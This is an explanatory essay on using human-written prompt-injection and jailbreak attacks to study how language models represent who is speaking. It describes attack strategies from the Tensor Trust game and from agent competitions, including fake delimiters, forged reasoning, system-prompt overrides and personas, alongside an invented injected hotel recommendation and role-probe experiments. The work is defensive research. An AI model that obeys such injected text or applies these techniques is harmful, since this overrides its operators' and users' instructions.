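# Using human-written attacks to study the internals of language models

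## Human-written attacks and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Companies turn these models into assistants by training them to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. People have been writing attacks, text meant to defeat that training, ever since. There are two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaking. Online game players, contestants in public competitions and hobbyists have written hundreds of thousands of them, and security researchers use the collections to test defences.

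Human-written attacks are also useful to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model. An attack can sharply change a model's behaviour with a few words, so researchers can compare the model's internal numbers with and without those words. They cannot tell from the text alone whether attacks that look similar also work similarly inside the model.

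### How a chat becomes one stream

A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives them as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a model trained for chat still only continues a sequence, and that software joins the messages together and inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. These markers are role tags, and a role is the labelled source of a stretch of text. The usual roles are system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (the model's working before a reply) and tool (whatever a search, program or web page returns). Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and either would do much worse with the wrong ones.

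The writer of a message normally cannot add a role tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that providers sanitise typed imitations, so a tag typed into the chat box may reach the model as several ordinary tokens instead of one special token. They trace the tags to a formatting habit from 2020, when people typed speaker labels into GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, because without them it might continue a question with another question.

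OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, bases the authority of a message's instructions on the message's role. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. But the model receives the role tag in the same stream as everything else, and the wording of a sentence is also evidence of its source.

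Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about walking trails near a small town. The assistant fetches the page and the software puts its text between tool tags. Among the paragraphs on distances and parking there is one line addressed to the assistant, telling it to recommend a hotel called the Alder. The user never asked about hotels. If the summary recommends the Alder, the attack has succeeded. (The page and the hotel are invented.)

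### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The hotel line is a prompt injection: text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow the attacker's instruction instead of its operator's or user's. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the model's input as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as web pages and emails. Text that the attacker places in u makes a direct injection, and text in d makes an indirect one, like the hotel line. The attacker looks for a text x that maximises

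Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective and JUDGE is a fixed test of whether the response meets it. The probability is there because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers estimate it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker asked.

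A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike a prompt injection, it doesn't need an operator's instruction to override. The attacker is also usually a different person. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) observes that the jailbreaker is typically the user, while an indirect injection arrives through content that the assistant retrieves. People confuse the two terms, and Willison (2024) complained that "prompt injection" was being used to mean jailbreaking. Some attacks are both, but Damianakis and Psounis give an example of each on its own. Making a translation tool write code breaks only the application's rules, while using a role-play prompt to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is purely a jailbreak.

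The difference matters for work on internals because a mechanism that explains one sort of attack may have nothing to do with the other. A jailbreak has to get past whatever produces refusals. Recommending a hotel is harmless, and a model would do it for any user who asked, so the hotel line must succeed some other way, perhaps through how the model handles the line's source.

### Layers, directions and interventions

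Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which passes through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer's work as two additions:

h′ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(h₍ℓ₋₁₎)

h₍ℓ₎ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h₍ℓ₎ is the state after layer ℓ. Each layer adds to the state instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The MLP is a block of arithmetic applied to each token separately. Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of information from them in proportion to those weights. In this design, only attention moves information between tokens. So if the hotel line causes the Alder to appear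 in the summary, information must have travelled through one or more heads from that line to where the model writes its answer, possibly via tokens in between.

To find out what an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. An even simpler method, which needs no training, is to average the activations of each of two groups of texts and subtract one average from the other to get a difference-of-means direction.

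In a simplified two-dimensional example, a researcher records the activation of one token in each of four short texts. Two of the texts are in user tags and give (4, 4) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 3). The other two are in tool tags and give (0, 1) and (2, −1), with mean (1, 0). The difference between the means is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, √(16 + 9) = 5, gives the unit direction v = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting an activation on v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The user mean projects to 5.8 and the tool mean to 0.8, so the midpoint is 3.3.

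Now take a token from the hotel line, with activation (5, 0). Its projection is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.0. That is on the user side of the midpoint, although the software put the line in tool tags. Ye and colleagues call such a mismatch role confusion, and they built their role probes to measure it. To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts 4.0 × v from the activation:

(5, 0) − (3.2, 2.4) = (1.8, −2.4).

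The new projection is 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 2.4 = 0. Whatever lay at right angles to v is untouched.

| Change to the activation (5, 0) | Result | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 4.0 |
| Remove v | (1.8, −2.4) | 0 |
| Move the projection to the tool average | (2.44, −1.92) | 0.8 |
| Subtract the whole difference, (4, 3) | (1, −3) | −1.0 |
| Subtract (3, −4), equally long but in another direction | (2, 4) | 4.0 |

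Subtracting the whole difference is an example of steering, which means adding a chosen direction, scaled up or down, to the activation while the model runs. Here it overshoots, because −1.0 is below the tool average. Strong enough steering moves the activation somewhere that no ordinary text would put it, and any odd behaviour that follows is weak evidence about the property. The same arithmetic, applied to requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, gives the refusal direction, which matters for jailbreaks.

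Ablation means removing part of a model's internal activity, such as a direction or the whole output of a head. A researcher can replace the output with zeros or with its average over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say that using the average is slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value in the model.

Both versions are imprecise, because a head's output may carry the page's language and topic as well as the thing under study. Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-specialists, uses landmarks as an example. A researcher runs a model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and saves an activation. They then insert that activation into a run on the same sentence about the Colosseum and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

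For the trail page, the researcher would prepare two copies, one with the hotel line and one with a line of equal length about where to park. Say the score measures how strongly the model prefers the Alder to a trail name as the next word, and it is 6 with the hotel line and −2 with the parking line. The researcher repeats the hotel run with one head's output copied from the parking run. If the score falls to 0, that head accounts for (6 − 0) / (6 − (−2)), or 75%, of the gap.

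Copying in the other direction tests something different. If copying activations from the parking run into the hotel run removes the recommendation, the activations they replaced were necessary for the attack. If copying activations from the hotel run into the parking run produces the recommendation, the copied activations were sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two heads each carry the command and either is enough for the attack, knocking out one may change nothing. If the attack needs both, restoring only one does nothing. Models also have backup heads that become active when others fail, and in one study these compensated for about 70% of the loss.

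Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If the parking line had also addressed the assistant, the comparison would have missed any component that responds to being addressed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different score or altering the prompt in a different way could also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

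### Why use attacks that people wrote

Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ strings of fifty tokens. Automated methods search that space. One of them, GCG, swaps tokens using the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input) and often produces a jumble of word fragments. The jumble may work very well as an attack, but it gives a researcher little idea what to look for inside the model.

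A human attacker usually starts from a guess about what the model will get wrong. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2023), a collection of over 126,000 attacks from an online game, contrasts its players' attacks, which have a readable structure, with automatically generated ones, which are often hard to interpret. An attack that imitates the user suggests that the model infers who is speaking partly from wording. A fake delimiter, a string that pretends to mark the end of one part of a prompt, suggests that the model infers boundaries from text that anyone can type. The tools above can test these hypotheses about the model's internals.

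Readable attacks also allow small, controlled edits. A researcher can write the hotel line plainly, then with a typed label attributing it to the user, then with a label attributing it to a tool, without changing any other words. Ye and colleagues made a similar edit to forged reasoning, and changing one two-word phrase lowered the attack success rate. When an attack is a jumble of fragments, it is hard to tell which feature an edit has changed.

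Human-written attacks have drawbacks as research tools. They often combine several tricks, so a success does not show which trick worked. They are also public, and developers train models against them. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which human red-teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, reached success rates near 100% against leading models of late 2025, while the same models did almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks. Ye and colleagues also distinguish a model that has learned to recognise known attacks from one that correctly registers that a command came from a tool. When an attack fails, the model's behaviour does not show which of these is the reason. Machine-optimised strings remain useful where the old human attacks no longer work, because a researcher can generate new ones for the model being studied.

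### Three grades of evidence

An experiment may show that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, that the property predicts which attacks succeed, or that changing it changes the model's behaviour. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and each can be wrong for different reasons.

Decoding is the easiest to demonstrate. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless inputs score 0.5 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not measure the number of false alarms, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold and how rare attacks are.

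A probe can score well for the wrong reason. If it is trained on pages with and without lines like the hotel line, it might detect only imperative verbs. Researchers can guard against this by including harmless pages that contain commands for human readers. They can also hold out all attacks that use a particular strategy, for example by training the probe on imitations of the user and testing it on fake delimiters. If the score collapses, the probe has learned features specific to the training strategy. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its high score mostly reflects its ability to memorise.

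Even a sound probe may detect something that the rest of the model never uses. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models that misbehave when given a hidden trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it from a difference of means, using prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour, and it reached an AUROC above 99%. They explained that triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This separation makes it easier to build an alarm, but it also means that the high score is little evidence about mechanism.

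Testing whether a signal predicts success requires comparing attacks that worked with attacks that failed. A detector that perfectly separates attacks from harmless pages could still do no better than chance at predicting which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues report that their role-probe scores, computed from the input alone, do predict success. But a common cause could produce such a result. If attacks that imitate the user score high on some internal signal and also happen to succeed often, the signal will predict success across a mixed collection even if it plays no part in the outcome. So the researcher should check that the signal still predicts success within each kind of attack and among attacks of similar length, and then on kinds that weren't used to choose the signal.

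Showing that a property affects behaviour requires an intervention. Suppose that subtracting the user-minus-tool difference from the hotel line's activations makes the Alder disappear from the summary. Any change of that size might have done the same by damaging the computation, so the control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. The last row of the table shows such a control. It left the projection at 4.0 because, with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. When the intervention ablates heads, the control is to ablate the same number of heads at random. The researcher also has to check that the assistant can still summarise trail pages, since a model that can no longer write coherent text would also leave out the hotel.

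If the push instead changes nothing, the direction may be irrelevant, or the push may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer. A positive control, a case where the method should produce an effect, helps to tell these apart. Here, the same push at the same layer should change some behaviour already known to depend on the direction. Even if it does, the null result can still mislead, because a second pathway may carry the same information. The attack itself needs a similar check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes in its patching checklist a step to confirm that the change of prompt measurably shifts behaviour. If the model already ignores the hotel line, there is no successful attack for patching to explain.

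A steering vector can affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour by a route the model does not normally take, so Barez and colleagues treat steering as evidence of causal influence, not an explanation of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts tested. For example, an attention head that carries the command from the hotel line may do nothing when the attacker uses a fake delimiter instead.

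## Sorting human attacks into kinds: the Tensor Trust game and later competitions

A researcher needs a way to sort attacks into kinds before looking for the mechanism behind any one kind. One early attempt used data from Tensor Trust, a 2023 online game. Each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model and tried to rob the other players.

A player's defence had three parts: an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The instructions usually told the model to reply "access granted" to the right code and reject everything else. Attackers could not see the defence. The game put the attacker's text between the two instructions, where the code would normally go, and sent the result to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model replied "access granted", the attacker took part of the defender's money. Attackers could hijack the model, by getting it to say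 the phrase without the code, or extract the code and then type it in.

An attack succeeded if the model's reply matched a two-word string, so nobody had to judge whether the reply was harmful. The game rejected any defence that did not let in a player with the right code, which kept players from just telling the model to refuse everyone. Toyer and colleagues released 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct, along with the model's replies, timestamps and anonymous player numbers.

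### Sixteen strategies from 3,912 successes

Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 different attacks that appeared to have worked, 2,326 of them extractions and 1,586 hijacks. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The chance that a token in attack d is w is

P(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) φ(k, w),

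where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in the attack and φ(k, w) is the probability of token w within that topic. The software adjusts both sets of numbers to fit the whole collection. It has no information about strategies, only about which tokens tend to occur together.

This gave 41 topics. Toyer and colleagues read ten random attacks from each topic, wrote a description, dropped the topics that made no sense and merged similar ones, which left 16 strategies. The table lists nine of them. The researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo without examining its activations, so the right-hand column contains only conjectures about what might be going wrong inside the model if each strategy works the way its wording suggests.

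| Strategy | What the attacker does | Attacks | Internal failure it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Requests or orders the prompt or the winning phrase | 374 | A late command counts as much as an early one, whoever wrote it |
| Repeated characters | Opens with a long run of the same characters | 304 | The run weakens the influence of earlier text |
| Response prefix | Tells the model to begin with its usual rejection, then print the prompt | 221 | Whatever blocks disclosure acts only on the first words of a reply |
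| End ambiguity | Opens with a line, often styled as a marker, implying that the earlier text was unclear or wrong | 193 | The model infers boundaries from typed text |
| Update instructions | Adds new instructions or cancels old ones | 161 | Attention moves from the old instruction to the new one |
| Write code | Asks for the prompt as code or a manual | 126 | The rule against disclosure does not carry over to another format |
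| Sentient door | Gives the model a character with a new access code | 109 | The character's rules displace the operator's |
| artisanlib | Includes this rare token | 83 | A token with little training disturbs the processing of nearby text |
| Few-shot | Types examples of the model granting access | 26 | The model treats typed dialogue as its own earlier replies |

Toyer and colleagues call the counts very rough estimates. The sixteen counts add up to 1,839, so fewer than half of the 3,912 attacks fall under any named strategy. The method can also miss attacks that combine strategies. An attack's topic probabilities add up to 1, and the method assigned it to a topic only at a probability of 0.5 or more. An attack that was 45% fake marker, 35% repeated characters and 20% role-play would count under none of them.

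Such a model also doesn't use word order, so it can't distinguish "trust the system and ignore the user" from "trust the user and ignore the system", although the two instructions give authority to opposite sides.

### How copying inflated the counts

Players could read every attack on their own account, and many reused them. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the game's full database of 563,349 records, which includes players' tests of their own defences. For each attack a player received, the paper samples up to five others that were circulating among similar accounts at the same time but never reached that player. Within a week, players had used 10.0% of the attacks that had robbed them against somebody else, compared with 0.03% of the sampled attacks they had not received.

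In 23.2% of successful hijacks, the attacker had received the text before first using it, and in another 14.8% the attacker had received a close variant before using the text. In only 48.1% was the attacker the first recorded user of the text. One "sentient door" text reached 302 players, and 38 of them used it on others within a week.

The counts in the table therefore partly measure how widely a text spread. Toyer and colleagues removed exact duplicates before running the topic model, but edited copies remained. Their filter for hijacks also favoured texts that were circulating, because it kept only those that players had used against more than one account. They also saw the strategies arrive in waves, with mostly direct requests at first, then the sentient door, then artisanlib.

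Players tended to copy attacks that had succeeded. When the model's reply began with the winning phrase but carried on, the game counted the attack as a failure, and players reused only 1.0% of these attacks, close to the 0.72% for other failures. A strategy's popularity is therefore some evidence that it worked on the models in the game. But players copied whole texts, so a useless opening line could spread because the sentence after it was effective.

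Anyone training a probe on these attacks should put near-copies of a text all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise the probe can score well just because the test texts closely match ones it was trained on. One way to group near-copies comes from Chen and colleagues, who sorted 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families by how many five-character sequences the texts shared. A coder who did not know the groupings judged that 98% of the sampled pairs within a family used the same technique.

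### Swapping the role labels

Toyer and colleagues also experimented with message roles. In the game, the opening defence went into a system message, while the attacker's text and the closing defence went into user messages. They tried five ways of assigning these roles, using 100 random samples from their benchmarks of hijacking and extraction attacks.

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 25% of the hijacks with the game's own labels, 31% when every part had the user label and 19% when every part had the system label. Resistance to extraction varied between 27% and 35%. In another arrangement, the attacker's text had the system label and both halves of the defence had the user label. A model that gave priority to system messages should have done far worse here, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still resisted 28% of the hijacks. It mainly did worse at accepting the correct access code, which it did 86% of the time instead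 of 99%.

So the labels had little effect on this model's behaviour, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 100 samples, a rate near 25% has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The choice of samples probably also hid some of the effect. The benchmarks include an attack and defence pair only if the attack had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many cases in which the role labels had protected GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore have been excluded before the experiment began.

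The result also doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to represent who was speaking or represented it internally but gave it no weight, because behaviour alone cannot separate the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an early model, and developers have since trained models to rank instructions by role.

### Competitions against agents

Later contests targeted agents, models that can use tools such as email, databases and shops. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

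Zou and colleagues grouped the successful attacks with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. They linked two attacks on different tasks if their cosine was above 0.9 and treated each connected group as a cluster.

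Linking can put unlike texts in the same cluster through a chain of similar ones. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, so two attacks that each link to a third may be up to 52° apart, which is a cosine of only 0.62. The clusters that Zou and colleagues present had an average similarity above 0.9, which rules out the loosest chains. These clusters are close to a set of templates, each with a blank for the harmful task. One template worked on 58% of the tested behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

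To identify broader strategies, they used a coarser map of the attacks and read attacks themselves. Among the most common strategies were system-prompt overrides, which imitate a system message to add an exception to the rules or replace them. Variants of these overrides broke every model. Other strategies were to pretend that a new session had begun or to use faux reasoning, which is text that imitates the model's private reasoning. Players of Tensor Trust had no reason to invent faux reasoning, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not write out its reasoning before it replied. The kinds of attack change as developers change the format that models learn.

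A follow-up contest covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 271,588 attempts from 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its reply to the user. This matters for work on internals because an attempt the judges scored as a failure may still have made the model follow the injected instructions.

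To find strategies, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model tag each submission with up to eight short descriptions, more than 150,000 in total. They converted the descriptions to lists of numbers and grouped them into nearly 1,000 clusters using k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups. Language models then summarised the clusters and reduced their number, and the researchers settled on 27 strategies after checking by hand.

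All but three of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Forged reasoning had the highest rate, at 4.3%, followed by fake syntax and delimiters at 4.0%. Explicit orders to override the rules and impersonation of an authority or the user both had rates of 3.4%. The rates are similar partly because the average attempt used four strategies, so each rate is an average over attacks that mostly contained other strategies as well.

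Suppose fake delimiters raise the success rate from 2% to 6% and claims of urgency have no effect. If three-quarters of the urgent attacks also contain fake delimiters, urgent attacks succeed 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5% of the time. If only a quarter of the other attacks contain them, those attacks succeed 3% of the time. Urgency then looks effective because it often appears with fake delimiters. Controlled edits, which add or remove one strategy at a time, avoid this problem.

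A few people also strongly influenced the results. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and each of the four with the widest reach came from a single person. The biggest cluster, 63 attacks that frame the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Its reach suggests that the models share a weakness, but it reflects one person's idea, so it is limited evidence of what human attackers do in general.

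### Sorting by how an attack is built

Damianakis and Psounis based PIAtlas, their October 2026 taxonomy, on the model rather than on the attack texts. They asked what a model has to determine before it acts on an instruction, such as where the text came from and whether there is a reason to comply. This gave them six classes, each covering a part of an attack that the attacker can change while asking for the same thing. The classes are divided into 34 techniques. An attack can belong to several classes, and each label is linked to the words that justify it.

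They labelled 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The last two columns give the share of templates in each class.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | An order to drop earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source | A fake role tag or tool result | 35% | 76% |
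| Legibility | Encoding or another language | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | A claim of authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | A persona or a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the response | A forced opening or format | 8% | 12% |

People attacking a live defence imitated trusted sources and disguised their text far more often than benchmark authors did, partly because of the defence itself. LLMail-Inject ran filters alongside the assistant, and an encoded command may have succeeded because a filter could not read it. In that case, a researcher would find no failure inside the assistant.

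Damianakis and Psounis describe their six decisions as a simplified model of behaviour, not of architecture. They say two classes should merge if models turn out to handle them in a single decision. Their scheme currently puts fake role tags and claims of authority in ordinary prose in different classes. If both turned out to alter the same internal estimate of who is speaking, the distinction would reflect how the attacks are written rather than how the model processes them.

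They also tested whether automatic clustering of the templates would recover their labels. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. An ordinary encoding scored 0.36. The score rose to 0.51 when they instructed the encoder to represent how an attack is built rather than the request it contains.

Templates that used the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different benchmarks. Pairs picked at random shared a cluster 15% of the time. The clusters largely reflected each benchmark's writing style. A probe trained on clusters like these could also learn that style, so a fair test uses attacks of the same kind from a different collection.

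Whether a sentence is an attack can also depend on its context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The paper therefore classifies the injected text together with the user's task and the system's rules, along nine dimensions. The example would also make a good experiment on internals. A researcher can keep the sentence fixed and change only the user's request, so that no difference in the activations can come from the sentence's wording.

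### Fixed benchmarks and people who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks also becomes less informative as developers build defences against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against this defence, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

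In an online contest with over 500 participants, human attackers broke all of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeds, so the human result does not mean that a typical human attack works. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, about 3% of attempts succeeded, though every model failed at least some of the time.

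Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with prompt-based defences and those that worked on the same models without them. Against models trained on known attacks as a defence, their automated attacker mostly succeeded by imitating system prompts. The training may have taught the models to recognise known attacks rather than who is speaking, a distinction that Ye and colleagues draw. The models might also identify the speaker correctly and obey the attack anyway.

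### From a cluster of texts to a mechanism

These sorting methods compare texts with other texts, and use the model under attack only to decide which attacks count as successful. Damianakis and Psounis state that they do not treat their encoder's space as the target model's own. A cluster can therefore suggest a mechanism in the target model, but it is not evidence that the mechanism exists.

One version of the hotel line on the trail page might follow a fake end-of-page marker, while another copies the user's chatty style. A topic model would put them in different groups, yet both might work by making the assistant represent the line as the user's. Two lines might also begin with the same fake marker but work for different reasons. The assistant might respond to the marker in one, but ignore it in the other and respond to a threat in the next sentence.

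Researchers can test whether a cluster of attacks corresponds to a real mechanism by intervening on the model. Suppose that removing some direction from the activations stops 80% of the previously successful fake-delimiter attacks and 10% of the role-play ones, while removing a random direction stops few of either. The fake-delimiter cluster would then correspond to something in the model. If removing the first direction stopped 80% of both, the clustering would probably have split one mechanism in two. If it stopped only the attacks containing one particular phrase, the cluster would be too broad, and the researcher should study the phrase.

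## Text that imitates a trusted speaker: the role-probe experiments

Ye and colleagues tested one mechanism that could explain several kinds of attack. They hypothesized that a model infers who is speaking mostly from how a text is written, and that an injected command succeeds when the model internally represents it as coming from a trusted role. To test this, they needed a way to measure which role a model assigns to each token, and an attack that should work only if the model assigns the wrong role.

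### Training a role probe

Every token in a real chat already has a role, but a probe trained to classify roles on such chats could learn the writing style and ignore the tags. The two go together, since user messages are mostly questions and requests, while a model's reasoning is often terse analysis.

For each model, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in a different role's tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. Because the five copies have the same words, a probe can distinguish them only by the tags' effect on the activations.

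Position could still have revealed the text's role. In many models, the reasoning comes before the reply in the assistant's turn, so text tagged as a reply would always start later. The researchers therefore put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before each reply, and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

They then recorded the activation h of every token in the passages, leaving out the tags themselves, and trained a probe at each layer. The probe gives each role r a score, z(r) = w(r)·h + b(r), where w(r) and b(r) are learned weights, and turns the scores into probabilities:

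P(r | h) = exp(z(r)) / Σₛ exp(z(s)),

where the sum runs over all the roles. Userness is P(user | h), the probability that the probe gives to the user role. CoTness, named after "chain of thought", is the same thing for the reasoning role, and Toolness for the tool role. With only three roles and scores of 2 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for reasoning, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Userness is 67%, Toolness 24% and CoTness 9%.

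The probe's probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot show that a text resembles none of the roles. A CoTness of 85% means the activation lies well on the reasoning side of boundaries learned from web text; it does not measure the model's confidence.

The researchers accepted a probe only if it could identify the tags around web text it had not seen and the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though its training had included no conversations. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a plain-language account of the work, that all the models they tried separated user text from assistant text well, but that fewer had a clearly separable reasoning role. The main CoTness results therefore come from gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters (learned numbers) whose weights OpenAI has published.

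### One conversation under three sets of tags

The first experiment used a short chat about growing tomatoes, made up of two user questions and gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and replies. Ye and colleagues ran the chat through the model first with the correct tags, then with no tags, and finally with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each text's original role.

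| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's replies | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the user's questions had a CoTness of only 3% and the replies 5%, so the probe was not just classifying all text as reasoning. CoTness barely changed when the tags were removed, although a probe that relied on the tags would have had nothing left to detect. When the reasoning was placed inside user tags, its Userness was 2%.

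Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for "this is my reasoning", and that both the tag and the writing style activate it, with style having the stronger effect. This is surprising because nothing in the probe's training rewarded a response to style.

The data also fit a weaker conclusion, that style shifts activations in the way a tag does but may also shift them in ways the probe ignores. Suppose the reasoning tag moves an activation by (2, 0) and a reasoning-like style moves it by (4, 3). A probe trained on tags will measure only the first number, so it will score the style higher than the tag. But the second number still distinguishes the two, and later layers could use it. The paper allows for this in a footnote, which calls the two signals the "same up to overlapping linear projections".

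Tracking roles inside a user message also has an innocent use. People paste chat logs into assistants and ask about them, so the model has to distinguish who wrote which part. High CoTness for pasted reasoning might reflect only this tracking. Finding out whether the model then relies on the pasted reasoning as if it were its own requires testing its behaviour.

### User-style text inside tool tags

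The hotel line on the trail page differs because it is user-like text in a tool result. To imitate this, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations written by real users and had each of four open models write its own replies. They then wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags. If Userness depended only on the tags, it would fall to about zero for the users' text.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
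|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88%. The models' own replies kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The pattern began in the early layers, and the tags did not override it in the later ones.

The tags had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, they cut the odds in favour of "user" from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1, though in the other three models the odds fell by half or less. (These odds are rough, because the percentages are averages over many tokens.) The probes also could not have passed their first check, on web text, if tags left no trace in the activations. Ye and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" (that is, in the activations).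 The boundary does exist there, but the style of a text can outweigh it.

A later study, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), measured the trace without the influence of style. It placed neutral descriptions, with no instructions and no "I" or "you", in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representation of the assistant version was distinct from those of the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify which messages were their own, including gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two of the four models in the table.

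Li and colleagues then edited the activations. At each layer, they found the eight directions that best separated the assistant version of a text from the user version, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. This cut the rate at which the models claimed to have written the message to at most 7%. Changing eight random directions had much less effect. So in these models, the role tag alone creates an internal difference that the models use when asked who wrote something.

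This doesn't refute the finding about style, because the neutral texts gave the models no conflicting cue. It also concerns how models distinguish their own words from everyone else's, whereas an attacker who imitates the user from a web page needs the model to confuse two outside speakers. The study had no tool messages, so it didn't test that case, but models may distinguish outside speakers less strongly. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and outside messages kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between user and system messages kept only 50%.

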